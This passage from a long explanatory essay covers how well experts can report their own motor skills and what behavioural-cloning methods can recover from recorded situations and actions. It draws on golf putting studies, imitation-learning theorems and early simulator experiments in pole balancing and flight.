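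Other experiments from the same work support them indirectly. *When Performance Fails* (Beilock, 2003) describes people who learned to putt and then had to perform for money. Those who had practised normally, or while listening for a word in a recording, putted worse under this pressure, but those who had practised in front of a video camera, expecting experts to review the film, did slightly better than before. In another experiment, pressure helped people early in training and harmed them later. Beilock interprets this to mean that pressure makes people attend to their stroke, which helps beginners but disrupts skilled players who aren't used to doing so. This is close to Polanyi's view of the batsman who looks at his bat.

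Talking about a stroke may also disrupt it. In *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, Flegal and Anderson had golfers learn a putting task, then either describe their actions in detail or do an unrelated verbal exercise, and then putt again. Describing the putt made the more skilled golfers worse, but not the less skilled ones. The more skilled group was only intermediate, so the effect on experts is uncertain. Still, interviewing a player between recordings may worsen their play in the later ones, so an engineer would be wiser to finish recording first.

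In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson dispute the finding about memory. Beilock and Carr had told the golfers to imagine a friend walking in, and to describe the putt in enough detail for the friend to copy it. This was a request for instructions, which golfers could give from what coaches had told them. The golfers also answered in writing and after a delay, having made at least 70 putts. An expert who left out the grip may have thought it too obvious to mention.

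### Thinking aloud

Anders Ericsson, the third of these authors, and Herbert Simon had argued for many years that verbal reports can be good evidence if researchers collect them properly. *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes* (Whitehead, Taylor and Polman, 2015) describes the levels of report they distinguished. At Level 1, people voice thoughts that are already in words. At Level 2, they put into words something else they are attending to, such as a sight or a smell. At Level 3, they explain their thoughts or give their motives. Ericsson and Simon trust the first two levels because speakers report only what they already have in mind. Explaining takes extra thinking, which can change how the person does the task, and the content of the explanation may come from general knowledge.

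Ericsson and Simon partly agree with Nisbett and Wilson. Nearly all of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence consists of reasons that people gave after the event because a researcher asked for them, and Ericsson and Simon distrust such reasons too. The remaining dispute is about how much of a skill the performer ever attends to.

Whitehead and colleagues had 30 skilled golfers and 30 novices take 30 putts each from three metres. A third stayed silent, a third reported their thoughts at Level 2 and a third also explained them. Nobody had to talk during the stroke. Talking did not measurably harm putting. The silent golfers holed 6.6 putts on average and the two talking groups 9.5 and 9.3, but the difference was not statistically significant.

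Asking for explanations did affect what people talked about:

| Average number of remarks about technique, over 30 putts | Reporting thoughts | Explaining them |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled golfers | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Novices | 1.6 | 8.9 |

Each figure came from only ten people, and the difference between skilled golfers and novices was statistically significant only when they had to explain. This complicates Beilock and Carr's result. Their golfers were in effect explaining the putt to a friend, so the novices may have written more about mechanics partly because they were asked to explain.

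Arsal and colleagues used Level 2 reports with 52 golfers and found that the more skilled half voiced more thoughts per putt (6.0 against 4.1), with a wider gap for two-metre putts than for one-metre putts. They regard this as evidence that experts keep conscious control over their performance, contrary to Beilock and Carr. But the gap Beilock and Carr found concerned the mechanics of the stroke, whereas much of the gap Arsal and colleagues found concerned strategy, such as judging the distance and planning the ball's path. Both of their groups voiced less than one thought about mechanics per putt, with no significant difference between them. The less skilled golfers were also hardly beginners, having played for almost six years on average.

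Together, the golf studies suggest that skilled players can report a lot about their plan but very little about the stroke. Thinking aloud suits putting because most of a putt is planning. The golfers in Arsal's study took about 18 seconds over each putt in silence and 22 seconds when thinking aloud. Someone returning a serve doesn't have even one extra second.

Whitehead and colleagues tested whether interviewing players later could substitute for having them think aloud during play. Six experienced golfers thought aloud and explained their thinking while playing six holes. They were then interviewed about two of the holes after ten minutes, two more after a day and the last two after another day. At ten minutes the golfers mentioned about as many considerations as they had on the course (35 against 38), but only about 41% matched. The match was 38% after a day and 40% after two, so most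 of the mismatch was present within ten minutes and can't be explained by memory fading over the following days. The interviews tended to leave out the score and the routines before a shot, such as taking a practice swing or picking a target to aim for.

These percentages are rough because the study had only six golfers, and two coders who classified the same sample of remarks agreed on only 71% of them. The remarks on the course were also an imperfect standard, since they included explanations. Even so, an engineer relying on the interviews would have collected about as many considerations as the golfers voiced on the course, with no sign that anything was missing.

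### Predicting a throw

The basketball player Stephen Curry often turns away from the basket before his shot arrives, as if he already knew the result. In *Can Stephen Curry really know?*, Maurer, Maurer and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can tell the result of a throw from the movement alone. Thirty people made 1,000 throws each in a computer version of a pub game, using a real lever to swing a virtual ball round a post at a target. After some practice, they had to say "hit" or "miss" on every second throw, with the ball vanishing from the screen as soon as they let go.

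Throwers can often predict correctly by luck, so Maurer and colleagues calculated a chance level for each one. If h is the share of throws that hit and p is the share the thrower predicts will hit, the chance level is hp + (1 − h)(1 − p). A thrower who hits 70% of the time and predicts a hit 80% of the time will be right on 62% of throws without knowing anything about the individual throws. The score is the improvement over chance as a percentage of the greatest possible improvement.

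The average score was 6%. At that score, the thrower in the example would be right on about 64% of throws instead of 62%. The effect is real but tiny, especially since the analysis left out near misses and grazing hits, which are presumably the hardest to predict. A few people scored around 20% or more, and better throwers also tended to predict better. A professional with years of practice may well do better than people who had just learned a laboratory game.

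Predicting also seems to make throws less accurate. People hit the target on 72% of ordinary throws and 56% of those they had to predict. Hiding the ball probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since the ball disappeared only after the throwing movement was over, though knowing that it would disappear may have distracted people. The throwers who lost the most accuracy were also the worst predictors.

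Pereira's joystick users, who could see the cursor, had some sense of how well a movement had gone, but Maurer's throwers, who could not see the ball, seem to have had much less.

### Getting at what experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview methods for finding the knowledge that experts leave out of ordinary explanations. The interviewer takes the expert through one real case at a time and asks, at each decision, what they noticed, what they expected and which options they considered. Interviewers often question several experts separately and combine the answers, because one may mention a step that another takes for granted. This approach resembles the patient, case-by-case work that Feigenbaum recommended for expert systems.

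These questions are better than just asking "why", because they mostly ask about what the expert was paying attention to. The answers still come from memory, and adding more experts helps only if at least one of them has noticed the cue. Reed and colleagues questioned 18 ball players and did not get the rule for catching from their answers.

Eye tracking works whether or not people notice where they are looking. In March 2026, Alex Armengol-Urpi and colleagues at MIT published an experiment in which 30 volunteers sorted more than 120 images into two groups without being told the rule. Every image had a shape on each side, and the right answer depended on a combination of shape, colour and pattern on one side only. MIT News' *How some skills become second nature* reports that the researchers tracked the volunteers' attention with cameras that recorded where they looked and sensors on the scalp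 that picked up brain waves. The two shapes flickered at different rates, too fast to see, and the sensors showed which flicker the brain waves were following.

At first the volunteers looked all over the images and more or less guessed. By the end they were more accurate, and their gaze and attention had moved to the side that mattered. But in a survey, they said they had attended to the whole image. The researchers then showed them maps of their own gaze and attention, and their accuracy on further images improved again.

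The mismatch between the survey and the maps is better supported than the final improvement in accuracy. Accuracy had been rising throughout, so some of that improvement might have come from practice rather than from seeing the maps. Only a comparison with people who carried on without the maps could separate the two effects. The "experts" were participants in the later part of a single experiment, who had several seconds to sort each still picture. Armengol-Urpi is now extending the approach to glassblowing and table tennis, where the action is much faster.

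A gaze map helps someone recording an expert by showing which part of the scene the camera must capture clearly, but it doesn't show what the expert takes from that part. The MIT maps marked the correct side of the image but not the combination of shape, colour and pattern that decided the answer. They also wouldn't help with what the rower feels in the palm or the push that a driver feels in the seat.

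A recording can replace an expert's account of most things, but not of the reasons for an action. The best way to check a stated reason is to change the supposed cause and see whether the action changes, as Nisbett and Wilson did.

| What the expert reports | How far to trust it | A better source |
|---|---|---|
| **Outcome** ("That one will miss") | A little better than chance when the result is hidden, as Maurer and colleagues found; better throwers did better | A record of the result |
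| **Goal** ("I'm aiming left of the hole") | Fairly far, if the expert says it before or during the task; later interviews leave some goals out | Thinking aloud, where there is time |
| **Cue** ("I watch for the highest point") | As a suggestion to test; catchers named the wrong cue, and the MIT volunteers did not know where they had been looking | Eye tracking, and more sensors than the expert asks for |
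| **Timing** ("I reacted when I saw it move") | Not for fast actions; in Castiello's experiment the hand began to correct well before people reported the change | Synchronised clocks on all the sensors |
| **Movement** ("I turned the wheel left, then straightened it") | Very little, even immediately afterwards | Motion and force sensors |
| **Reason** ("I did it because...") | Least of all when someone asks for it afterwards, however confident it sounds | An experiment that varies the supposed cause |

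## Theory: what a learner can recover from recorded situations and actions

Behavioural cloning is unaffected by wrong explanations because it makes no use of explanations at all. The program starts from N recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a. It searches a set of candidate policies, such as every possible setting of a network's weights, for the policy π that minimises

(1/N) Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

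Here ℓ penalizes the difference between the predicted action and the recorded one. It might be the squared difference for a steering angle, or 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one for a choice such as whether to brake. The formula doesn't include the expert's reasons, so the logs of two cyclists who ride identically produce the same clone, even if one explains countersteering correctly and the other gets it backwards.

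Some methods look for an expert's reasons in the recorded behaviour, so the expert doesn't have to state them. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), contrasts learning how an expert acts with inferring why. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers why by searching for a reward that the recorded behaviour would serve well, and then trains a policy to pursue that reward.

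With a squared penalty and unlimited data, the best possible clone takes the average of the expert's actions in each recorded situation, E[a | s]. This average can be a bad choice. If an expert passes a tree on the left half the time and on the right the other half, a clone that takes the average action hits the tree. Many newer policies, such as *diffusion policies*, avoid this by choosing at random among likely actions.

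Even a policy of that kind can recover only how the expert's actions relate to what the log contains. This amounts to the skill only if the log contains what the expert responded to, the clone's small errors don't build up, and the data include the emergencies the clone will have to handle.

### Inputs the recording leaves out

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate hidden inputs, which the expert sees but the log omits, from noise that neither the expert nor the learner sees. They write the recorded action at time t as

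aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

where π_E is the expert's policy, u is what only the expert sees, and e is the noise. For a cyclist, u might be the sight of a pothole ahead that the log does not show, and e might be an unexpected jolt that turns the handlebars. The jolt is more troublesome than ordinary measurement error because it also changes the bicycle's path. It therefore links the recorded actions to the recorded situations in a way that has nothing to do with the rider's skill.

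A learner that never sees u can sometimes infer it from the history h, all the situations and actions recorded so far. Its best option is to average π_E(s, u) over the values of u that fit the history. Shao and colleagues tested this with simulated walking and running robots whose expert aimed for a changing target speed. The log left out the target, but an expert who has been speeding up for a while is probably aiming for a higher speed. A learner can use history in place of a hidden input that lasts long enough to affect the recorded variables, but not in place of a sudden event that the expert has not yet reacted to.

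Giving the history to an ordinary clone does not solve the problem of noise. The clone learns the average recorded action for each history, E[aₜ | hₜ], which equals the policy it ought to learn plus E[eₜ | hₜ]. That extra term is not zero, since recent jolts have affected both the history and the present action. Shao and colleagues get round this with an assumption that noise fades within k steps. The noise at time t then has no connection with the history up to time t − k, so the right policy π_h has to satisfy

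E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

The learner's errors must average to zero for every possible older history. Economists use the same technique, called instrumental variables, to separate causes from coincidences.

In a simulated task of setting airline ticket prices, the experts knew the seasonal demand, but nobody knew the fluctuating operating costs. From 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each, ordinary clones did about as badly as a random policy, whether or not they had the history. The corrected method came closest to the expert, but its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When the noise lasted 20 steps, the method performed close to one that ignored the hidden demand, because the older history contained little information about current demand.

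The method also requires the noise simply to add to the action, as when a jolt nudges the handlebars by two degrees, so it doesn't cover a jolt that makes the rider put a foot down. It also needs a value for k, which Shao and colleagues concede nobody can generally verify from the data.

Some hidden inputs don't affect how well a clone can perform. If a driver chooses between two equally good lanes according to mood, a clone can choose each lane as often as the driver does and do just as well. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a general test, based on a diagram of what causes what, for whether cloning can match the expert's performance. But whoever draws the diagram has to know that the hidden input exists.

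### A driver who brakes at a sound

An invented example shows how a clone can score well without learning the essential part of a skill. A driver cruises on a flat road at 20 metres per second. Whenever a horn sounds, the driver brakes steadily and stops four seconds later. The log records the car's speed and the driver's braking ten times a second, but no sound. One hour of driving gives 36,000 pairs of speed and braking. The horn sounds ten times in that hour, so the driver is braking in 400 of the pairs.

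The learner sees the current speed and the one before it, and learns to brake if the speed has just fallen. This rule is wrong when the driver first touches the brake, because the car has not slowed yet, and it may be wrong once more at the end of each stop. That makes at most 20 mistakes in 36,000, or 99.94% accuracy. A policy that never brakes would score 98.9%, so the learner seems to have learned something about braking.

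On the road, the clone doesn't brake for any of the ten horns. It predicts no braking when its speed is constant, and its speed stays constant until it brakes. If a headwind slows the car slightly, the clone brakes, which lowers the speed further, so it keeps braking until the car stops.

The driver's braking causes the fall in speed, but the clone uses the fall as a cue to brake. Researchers call this mistake causal confusion. Neither a thousand more hours of the same log nor a longer history of speeds would correct it, because the speed does not change until the driver reacts. Removing the previous speed from the input would eliminate the misleading cue, but the clone still could not detect the horn. An engineer could at least detect the problem by scoring only the first moment of each stop, where the rule is right zero times out of ten.

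Adding a microphone solves this problem. As with the pilot who waited for a radio instruction, asking the driver one question may be enough to show that the log should include sound.

Where a sensor is impossible, a person at the controls can act as one. Bareinboim and colleagues analyse systems that see what a human is about to do before choosing their own action. For example, a car could use the movement of the driver's foot towards the brake as evidence of a horn that its sensors missed. They prove that in some tasks, a learner that ignores the person's intended action keeps losing a fixed amount per step, on average, however long it practises. They suggest that a vehicle might ask for the driver's input for a limited share of the time, such as 10%. Because this approach depends on a driver's input, it can help to assist drivers but not to replace them.

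Sometimes a robot can never match an expert exactly, because it has different senses or a different body. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* that such a learner is bound to make some mistakes and has to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. For example, a robot that can't sense pressure couldn't learn from a log of a rower's movements which of its own errors are tolerable.

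### Small errors over many steps

Even with a complete recording, when a clone turns the handlebars wrongly, it changes the situation it faces next, and the expert may never have been in that situation. A program for recognising photographs doesn't have this difficulty, because a wrong label on one photograph has no effect on the next.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much damage this can do. Suppose the task lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (worst possible). Let εₜ be the chance that the clone would choose a different action from the expert at step t, in the situations the expert meets. The average of εₜ over all the steps is ε, the error rate an engineer would measure on a log not used to train the clone.

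Imagine the clone and the expert starting in the same situation, with the same bumps and gusts. Until the clone first chooses a different action, the two stay together and have the same cost. The chance that the first difference comes at step t is at most εₜ. After that, the clone may be somewhere the expert never went, so the worst case is a cost of 1 on every remaining step, and there are at most T of them. Adding up over all the steps gives

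extra cost ≤ ε₁T + ε₂T + … + ε_T·T = T × (Tε) = T²ε

For 200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the bound is 200² × 0.001 = 40. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number of mistakes would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. At 20 decisions a second, the task would take ten seconds, and a clone that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time could fail completely for the equivalent of two seconds, on average. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the bound.

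The expected loss reaches the full 40 steps only if the errors are concentrated at the start. If the clone has a 20% chance of a fatal mistake on the first step and makes no others, its average error rate is still 0.001, and it loses 200 steps one time in five. If the errors are spread evenly and the first one is still fatal, the expected loss is about 19 steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. With the same figures, the formula for that example gives about 18 mistakes.

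Many real mistakes are not fatal. If the expert could take over after any single wrong action and limit the extra cost to u, Ross and colleagues show that the total extra cost is at most uTε. With u = 5, the figure for the same task falls from 40 to 1. But ε here is the clone's error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. The original log contains no expert actions for those situations, so someone has to supply them as corrections.

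### When the length of the task stops mattering

The quadratic bound takes the error rate per step as given. But a clone might have a lower error rate on longer tasks, because each demonstration contains more to learn from. Foster and colleagues used this in 2024 to show that task length has no harmful effect in some cases. Their clone assigns a probability to every action and is penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the expert's action.

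A simplified argument shows why this is possible. Suppose the expert's policy is one of M candidates, all deterministic, and the learner picks a candidate that agrees with every action in n demonstrations. A policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in a run with probability p will agree with all n demonstrations with probability at most (1 − p)ⁿ. So, with 95% confidence, the chosen policy's p is at most ln(20M)/n. For a million candidates and 10,000 demonstrations, this bound is about 0.0017, which means the clone completes at least 99.8% of runs exactly as the expert would. The bound does not depend on the run length T, so it is the same for runs of 200 steps and 2,000.

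This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, whose ε would be smaller for the longer runs. A failure can still be worse in a longer run, but if all that matters is whether the rider arrives or falls, the length makes no difference.

The argument requires the learner to match the expert exactly, which is possible for chess moves or words in a sentence but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a learner sees n points on an unknown curve and has to predict the rest. The learner's typical error can be as small as 1/n, yet the chance that any new prediction is exactly right can be zero. If every difference counts as a mistake, however small, then ε is 1 and the quadratic bound is useless. Both of the earlier guarantees are therefore of little use for a skill like steering a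 bicycle.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Small steering errors might seem harmless if the machine naturally settles down after a disturbance. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that they can still grow exponentially. They construct tasks in which disturbances die away both when nobody touches the controls and when the expert is in charge. Let εₙ be the error a learner can achieve on the expert's own situations after n demonstrations, and let H be the number of steps. For any learner restricted to simple policies, at least one of these tasks produces an error in use of at least

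C × min(1.05ᴴ εₙ, 1/(ML²))

where C is a constant, and L and M limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's output can change. Over 200 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 17,000, so even a very small error reaches the ceiling set by the second term.

An invented machine shows where such growth comes from. Let x be the machine's distance from the expert's path, and suppose it shrinks to 0.9x at each step if nobody acts. On machine A, a control setting of u adds 0.15u to the distance. On machine B, the wiring is reversed and it subtracts 0.15u. The expert on A sets u = −x, the expert on B sets u = x, and in both cases the distance shrinks to 0.75x. If a learner uses B's rule on A, the distance becomes

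0.9x + 0.15x = 1.05x

and grows by 5% at every step. Experts who stay exactly on the path keep x at zero, so their logs give no sign of which machine they were using.

With this machine, the learner could stay safe by doing nothing. That fails in the construction by Simchowitz and colleagues, because doing nothing would not match the demonstrated actions, and any simple policy that does match them makes one of the possible machines unstable.

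The result applies to clones trained from the log by any method, including inverse reinforcement learning, as long as they cannot practise. It depends on the learner not knowing the machine's physics, because someone who knew that the machine was A could reject B's rule. For a bicycle, an engineer can use the inequality k > bg/V² to reject any clone that steers too weakly into a lean. The theorem establishes only that such tasks exist, not that steering a car or returning a serve is one of them.

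Tasks that need constant balancing are harder to learn from recordings. A slow bicycle falls over if nobody steers it, so errors don't die away on their own. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some systems of this kind, no method can avoid exponential growth in error if it learns only from recordings of the expert performing normally.

Their solution is to use demonstrations that are sufficiently "spread" around the expert's usual path. With such data, even plain cloning works, including on systems that need balancing. This is a problem for anyone who wants to record the very best performers. A superb cyclist on a smooth path hardly leans, so the log contains little about how to recover from a bad lean. Recordings of a good rider on a rough track might be more useful for teaching this.

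### Acting in chunks

The theorem about settling machines applies only to clones that respond smoothly to the present situation alone, so other policies can avoid its result. In simulations of their hard case, Simchowitz and colleagues found that a plain clone drifted badly, a diffusion policy drifted less, and a diffusion policy that carried out four or eight actions at a time did better still. Sending no commands eventually did better than every learned policy, because errors on that system fade by themselves.

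An action chunk is several future actions predicted at once from one observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that errors stop growing exponentially if the clone carries out long enough chunks without new observations and the machine settles by itself. During a chunk, the clone cannot react wrongly to its own errors, and the errors have time to die out.

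The invented machine shows the effect. The learner is on machine A but believes it is on B. At the start of each chunk it observes x and plans the actions x, 0.75x, 0.75²x and so on, because it expects the distance to shrink to three quarters at every step. After a chunk of ℓ actions on machine A, the distance is really

(2 × 0.9^ℓ − 0.75^ℓ) x

With a chunk of one action this is 1.05x, as before. With four it is just below x, so the error no longer grows, and with eight it is 0.76x. Although both learners have the same wrong belief about the machine, over 200 steps the one that looks at every step multiplies its error by about 17,000, while the one that looks every eighth step shrinks its error to about a thousandth of its initial size.

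Predicting eight actions and then using only the first would not help, because the learner would be reacting at every step again. Zhang and colleagues add that chunks are "not a silver bullet", because on a machine that does not settle by itself, errors grow while the clone acts without new observations. Robot arms often do settle, because the policy only chooses where the hand should go, and a separate fast controller moves the motors until it gets there.

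For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues propose adding small random disturbances to the controls during some of the demonstrations. The log records the expert's intended action, without the disturbance, so it shows how the expert recovers. They prove that one round of such recordings is enough to avoid exponential growth in the clone's error, provided that the physics and the expert's policy are smooth. They also keep some undisturbed demonstrations, because a clone trained only on disturbed ones learns a slightly different path. Using this method with a human expert requires controls that can record a command before altering it, and a person who can still perform well despite the disturbances.

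### Where fast human skill breaks the assumptions

Most of these results assume that the expert responds to the present situation, but people respond to what happened a moment ago. Suppose a target jumps sideways, the expert's hand reacts 0.1 seconds later, and the log records 100 situation-action pairs a second. The first ten pairs after the jump show the target in its new position and the hand moving as before. A clone given only the present situation therefore partly learns to ignore the jump.

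To account for the expert's delay in responding, an engineer can try to pair each action with the situation 0.1 seconds earlier, but one delay may not fit every movement. Motorcyclists, for example, take longer to lean the upper body than to push on the handlebars. Giving the clone the last half-second of history would cover both movements. But that history would also include what the expert had just been doing, which makes causal confusion more likely, as it did with the braking clone.

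Chunks have a similar drawback. At 50 actions a second, a chunk of eight actions lasts 0.16 seconds. The people in Castiello's experiment began to correct their reach sooner than that, so a clone that looked only at the start of each chunk could miss a change that a person would already be responding to. Shorter chunks let the clone react sooner but may be too short to stop errors from growing.

| Result | Main assumptions | Where fast skill may break them |
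|---|---|---|
| Correcting for noise with older history | Noise adds to the action and fades within a known time | A jolt can change the whole movement, and sudden events have no earlier history |
| Quadratic bound, T²ε | The log contains the whole situation, and each action either matches the expert's or does not | People use sounds and pressures that the log omits, and movements are only ever nearly the same |
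| No growth with length | The expert's policy is among the candidates, and the clone can match it exactly | The machine has a different body, and exact matches are impossible |
| Exponential growth | The physics is unknown, and the clone cannot practise | An engineer may know some of the physics or allow practice, which makes the outlook better |
| Action chunks | The machine settles by itself, and the expert responds to the present situation | Balancing tasks do not settle, and people respond after a delay |

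When an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer holds, but a clone may still do well, even on a task that no theorem covers. An engineer can find that out only by letting the clone act.

### Emergencies that never reach the log

All these guarantees concern average performance, and the averages depend on which situations are common. Suppose a certain emergency happens once in 10,000 hours of driving on average, and is equally likely at any time. The chance that a log of h hours contains none is

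e^(−h/10,000)

A 1,000-hour log has a 90% chance of containing no example of the situation. A 10,000-hour log contains one on average, but the chance that it contains none is still 37%. Lowering that chance to 5% requires about 30,000 hours, which would take a person who drives for an hour a day 82 years to record.

One example is also very little to learn from. To be 95% sure of recording at least ten examples, an engineer would need about 157,000 hours of driving. A thousand cars driving five hours a day could collect that in just over a month, so a company with a large fleet can get examples that no single expert could provide. The engineer would need more hours if emergencies cluster, as skids do in icy weather. A fleet that recorded only in summer might collect a million hours without one.

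Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis point out that a model can handle new situations that share a structure with those in its data, so the clone may not need an exact precedent. A clone that has seen many firm stops might brake harder when a car ahead stops suddenly, because the emergency resembles an ordinary stop. Its data help less if the right response is different in kind, such as swerving instead of braking. Emergencies can be even scarcer in a skilled driver's logs than in a poor driver's, because the skilled driver sees trouble coming and avoids it.

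The usual score would not reveal the gap. If the emergency lasts two seconds and the log has ten pairs a second, one emergency supplies 20 of the 360 million pairs in 10,000 hours. A clone that got all 20 wrong would lose less than 0.00001 percentage points of accuracy. Testers have to stage the emergency in a simulator or on a test track, and score it separately, to find out whether the clone can handle it.

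## Early cloning experiments: pole balancing, flight and cranes

A simulator lets researchers test a clone without risking a real machine. From about 1990, groups in several countries recorded people balancing poles, flying aircraft and driving cranes on simulators, then turned the recordings into controllers and ran these on the same simulators. Michie named behavioural cloning, though Šuc and Bratko (1999), in *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints*, think Donaldson was probably the first to do it, in 1964. Some researchers also asked people to explain the recorded skill, or even to write it as a program.

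### A week of programming and two recordings

Bratko's *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* describes an experiment at the University of Ljubljana in which eight students learned to control a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. At any moment they could push the cart left or right with 10 newtons. The cart started two metres from the middle of its track, and they had to bring it to the middle and keep it there for two seconds without letting the pole lean more than 45 degrees.

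The students saw four bars whose heights showed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn, but they did not know that there was a cart or a pole. The simulator ran at an eighth of real speed, and each student had 150 trials.

Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their skill as a program, with the four bar heights as its input and the push as its output. They thought about what they did, tested their programs on the simulator and revised them. A typical attempt was about 30 lines long. After about a week, no version could complete the task. The last one moved the cart to the centre, but the pole fell when the program tried to slow the cart.

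Control theory has a one-line solution, which is to multiply each of the four quantities by a suitable weight, add the results, and push in the direction given by the sign of the total. The students therefore failed to write a program for a task that needs only a very short one, although that short program may not describe what they were doing.

In their final report, they said that some of their decisions were reflexes they were probably unaware of. They also complained that the program could use only the current height of each bar, whereas they had relied on how long a bar had been moving in the same direction. If they were right, the required format excluded part of their skill from the start.

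Later one of the two, Andrej Zalar, cloned his own control skill. He recorded two runs, one from each side of the track, and gave the first ten seconds of each to a learning program called RETIS, which looked for formulas that predicted his pushes. Once he had found suitable settings, RETIS produced many different controllers that could do the task. Most were much shorter than the programs he had written by hand.

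This comparison was unfair. By then Zalar knew that he was balancing a pole, and he watched an animated picture of it instead of four bars. He also made the two recordings with special care, as if to teach a beginner. Knowing that the system is a pole on a cart probably also helps someone write a better program, but Bratko does not report that Zalar tried writing one again.

In one experiment, six volunteers learned to drive a simulated crane from a picture of it, and six others learned from bars without knowing that it was a crane. Sammut reports that the two groups did equally well. This suggests that people can acquire such a skill without a physical picture of the system, though the picture might still help them write the skill down.

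The clone had no advantage in its inputs, because it also used only the current values of the four variables. But RETIS had an easier task than the students, because it could use any formula that roughly matched the pushes, while they were trying to write down their own method.

### Why the clone switched so often

One of the controllers from RETIS divided the track into three zones with a formula for each. In the middle zone, the formula was approximately

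F = 0.3 + 11x + 9v + 132θ + 15ω

where x and v are the cart's position and speed, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and rate of turn. The controller pushed one way if F was positive and the other way if it was negative. The errors that RETIS gave for the three formulas were between 4 and 6. That is a poor fit to pushes that were always 10 newtons in one direction or the other, yet the controller balanced the pole and centred the cart.

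The clone did so in a different style from Zalar's. He usually pushed in one direction for five to eight time steps before switching, while the clone switched at almost every step, about five times as often.

The likely reason is that the clone had no memory of its last push. Suppose the pole twice passes through the same angle at the same speed, once while Zalar is pushing left and once while he is pushing right. Like the clone that hit the tree, a formula that depends only on the current state averages the two pushes to something close to zero. A slight movement of the pole is then enough to change the sign of F. The new push moves the pole back, and the sign changes again.

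The pole stays up because rapid switching acts much like a gentler force. Three pushes to the right and two to the left, for example, average out to a push of 2 newtons to the right. The one-line solution from control theory also switches rapidly, and Bratko found that the clone behaved more like that solution than like Zalar.

Bratko then tried to recover Zalar's own method. He replaced the numbers with signs, such as whether the pole was leaning left or right and which way it was rotating. He also added the direction of the previous push and dropped records in which none of these had changed, leaving 400 of the 999. A second learning program found a simple strategy in them, which was to push left while the pole was rotating left, and to keep pushing left as it came back up from a left lean, until it was upright or nearly so. The strategy on the right was the mirror image.

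This strategy does not use the cart's position, but experiments with the simulator suggested how Zalar could still have moved the cart. If he switched a little earlier on one side than on the other, the pole's swings would become lopsided and the cart would gradually speed up in one direction.

A controller built on this strategy behaved much more like Zalar, and it kept working when Bratko changed the starting state or the properties of the cart and pole. However, some of the resemblance was built in, because Bratko chose the controller's switching points partly by comparing its behaviour with Zalar's. The direction of the previous push is a form of history, which the students had said their programs lacked. They could not turn their skill into a program, but they had correctly identified a missing input. The recordings contained this information because the records were in order, but the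 usual cloning method ignores the order.

### Learning to fly

In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) applied cloning to a simulated aircraft. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right, turned back to the left, lined up with the runway and landed. The simulator saved a record whenever the pilot changed a control, up to 1,000 times per flight, which gave about 90,000 records altogether. Each contained the control settings and measurements such as airspeed, altitude and the angle of the wings.

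Sammut explains that the team cloned each pilot separately because people fly the same flight plan in different ways. One pilot may hold altitude with the throttle, and another with the elevators, the tail surfaces that tilt the nose up or down. The team divided the flight into seven stages and used Quinlan's program C4.5 to build a decision tree, a branching set of if-then tests, for each of the four controls in each stage, making 28 trees per pilot. The researchers wrote the code that decided when one stage ended and the next began, so the clones did not have to learn the order of the goals.

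The team also had to guess the pilots' response delay to pair each action with the earlier measurements that prompted it. Sammut says that pilots take at least a second to respond to a sudden event, but often see one coming and prepare for it. When a clone flew, the team delayed its actions by the same amount and smoothed them, because a program can otherwise move the stick instantly.

Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, report that the choice of delay was important to the success of cloning. The best value varied between tasks, between people, and even between situations for the same person. Researchers found it by systematically trying different values, so the delay in a successful clone should not be taken as a measurement of the pilot's reaction time.

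The delay also makes the rules misleading to read. One pilot's take-off tree pulls the stick back once the aircraft is moving, and stops pulling when the nose has risen by 4 degrees. But the delayed commands kept raising the nose to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's usual angle. A student pilot who followed the printed rule without the delay would climb too gently.

C4.5 also has no information about what causes what. More thrust raises the airspeed, so the two are linked in every take-off. A tree for thrust could easily use airspeed as its cue, much as the invented braking clone used its own falling speed. The team guarded against bad rules mainly by pruning, which means cutting branches off a tree. They pruned each tree more and more heavily, testing it in flight, until it could no longer control the aircraft, then kept the smallest tree that still worked. Pruning removes branches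 that depend on a few odd records, but it may leave in place a rule that treats an effect as a cause if the rule fits nearly every flight and does no harm on the standard plan.

The best clone flew the whole flight plan, including the landing, and Sammut describes the flying as very smooth. His review doesn't give the number of failed flights, so it is hard to tell how reliable the clones were.

They were also supposed to be readable, so that people could learn from them, but they largely failed at this. According to Bain and Sammut, the trees for landing came to 8,542 lines of code, based on 8,428 records. The line count exaggerates the size of the trees by up to a factor of two, but even half that many lines is too many to serve as an explanation of how to land.

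### Clones that did better than the person

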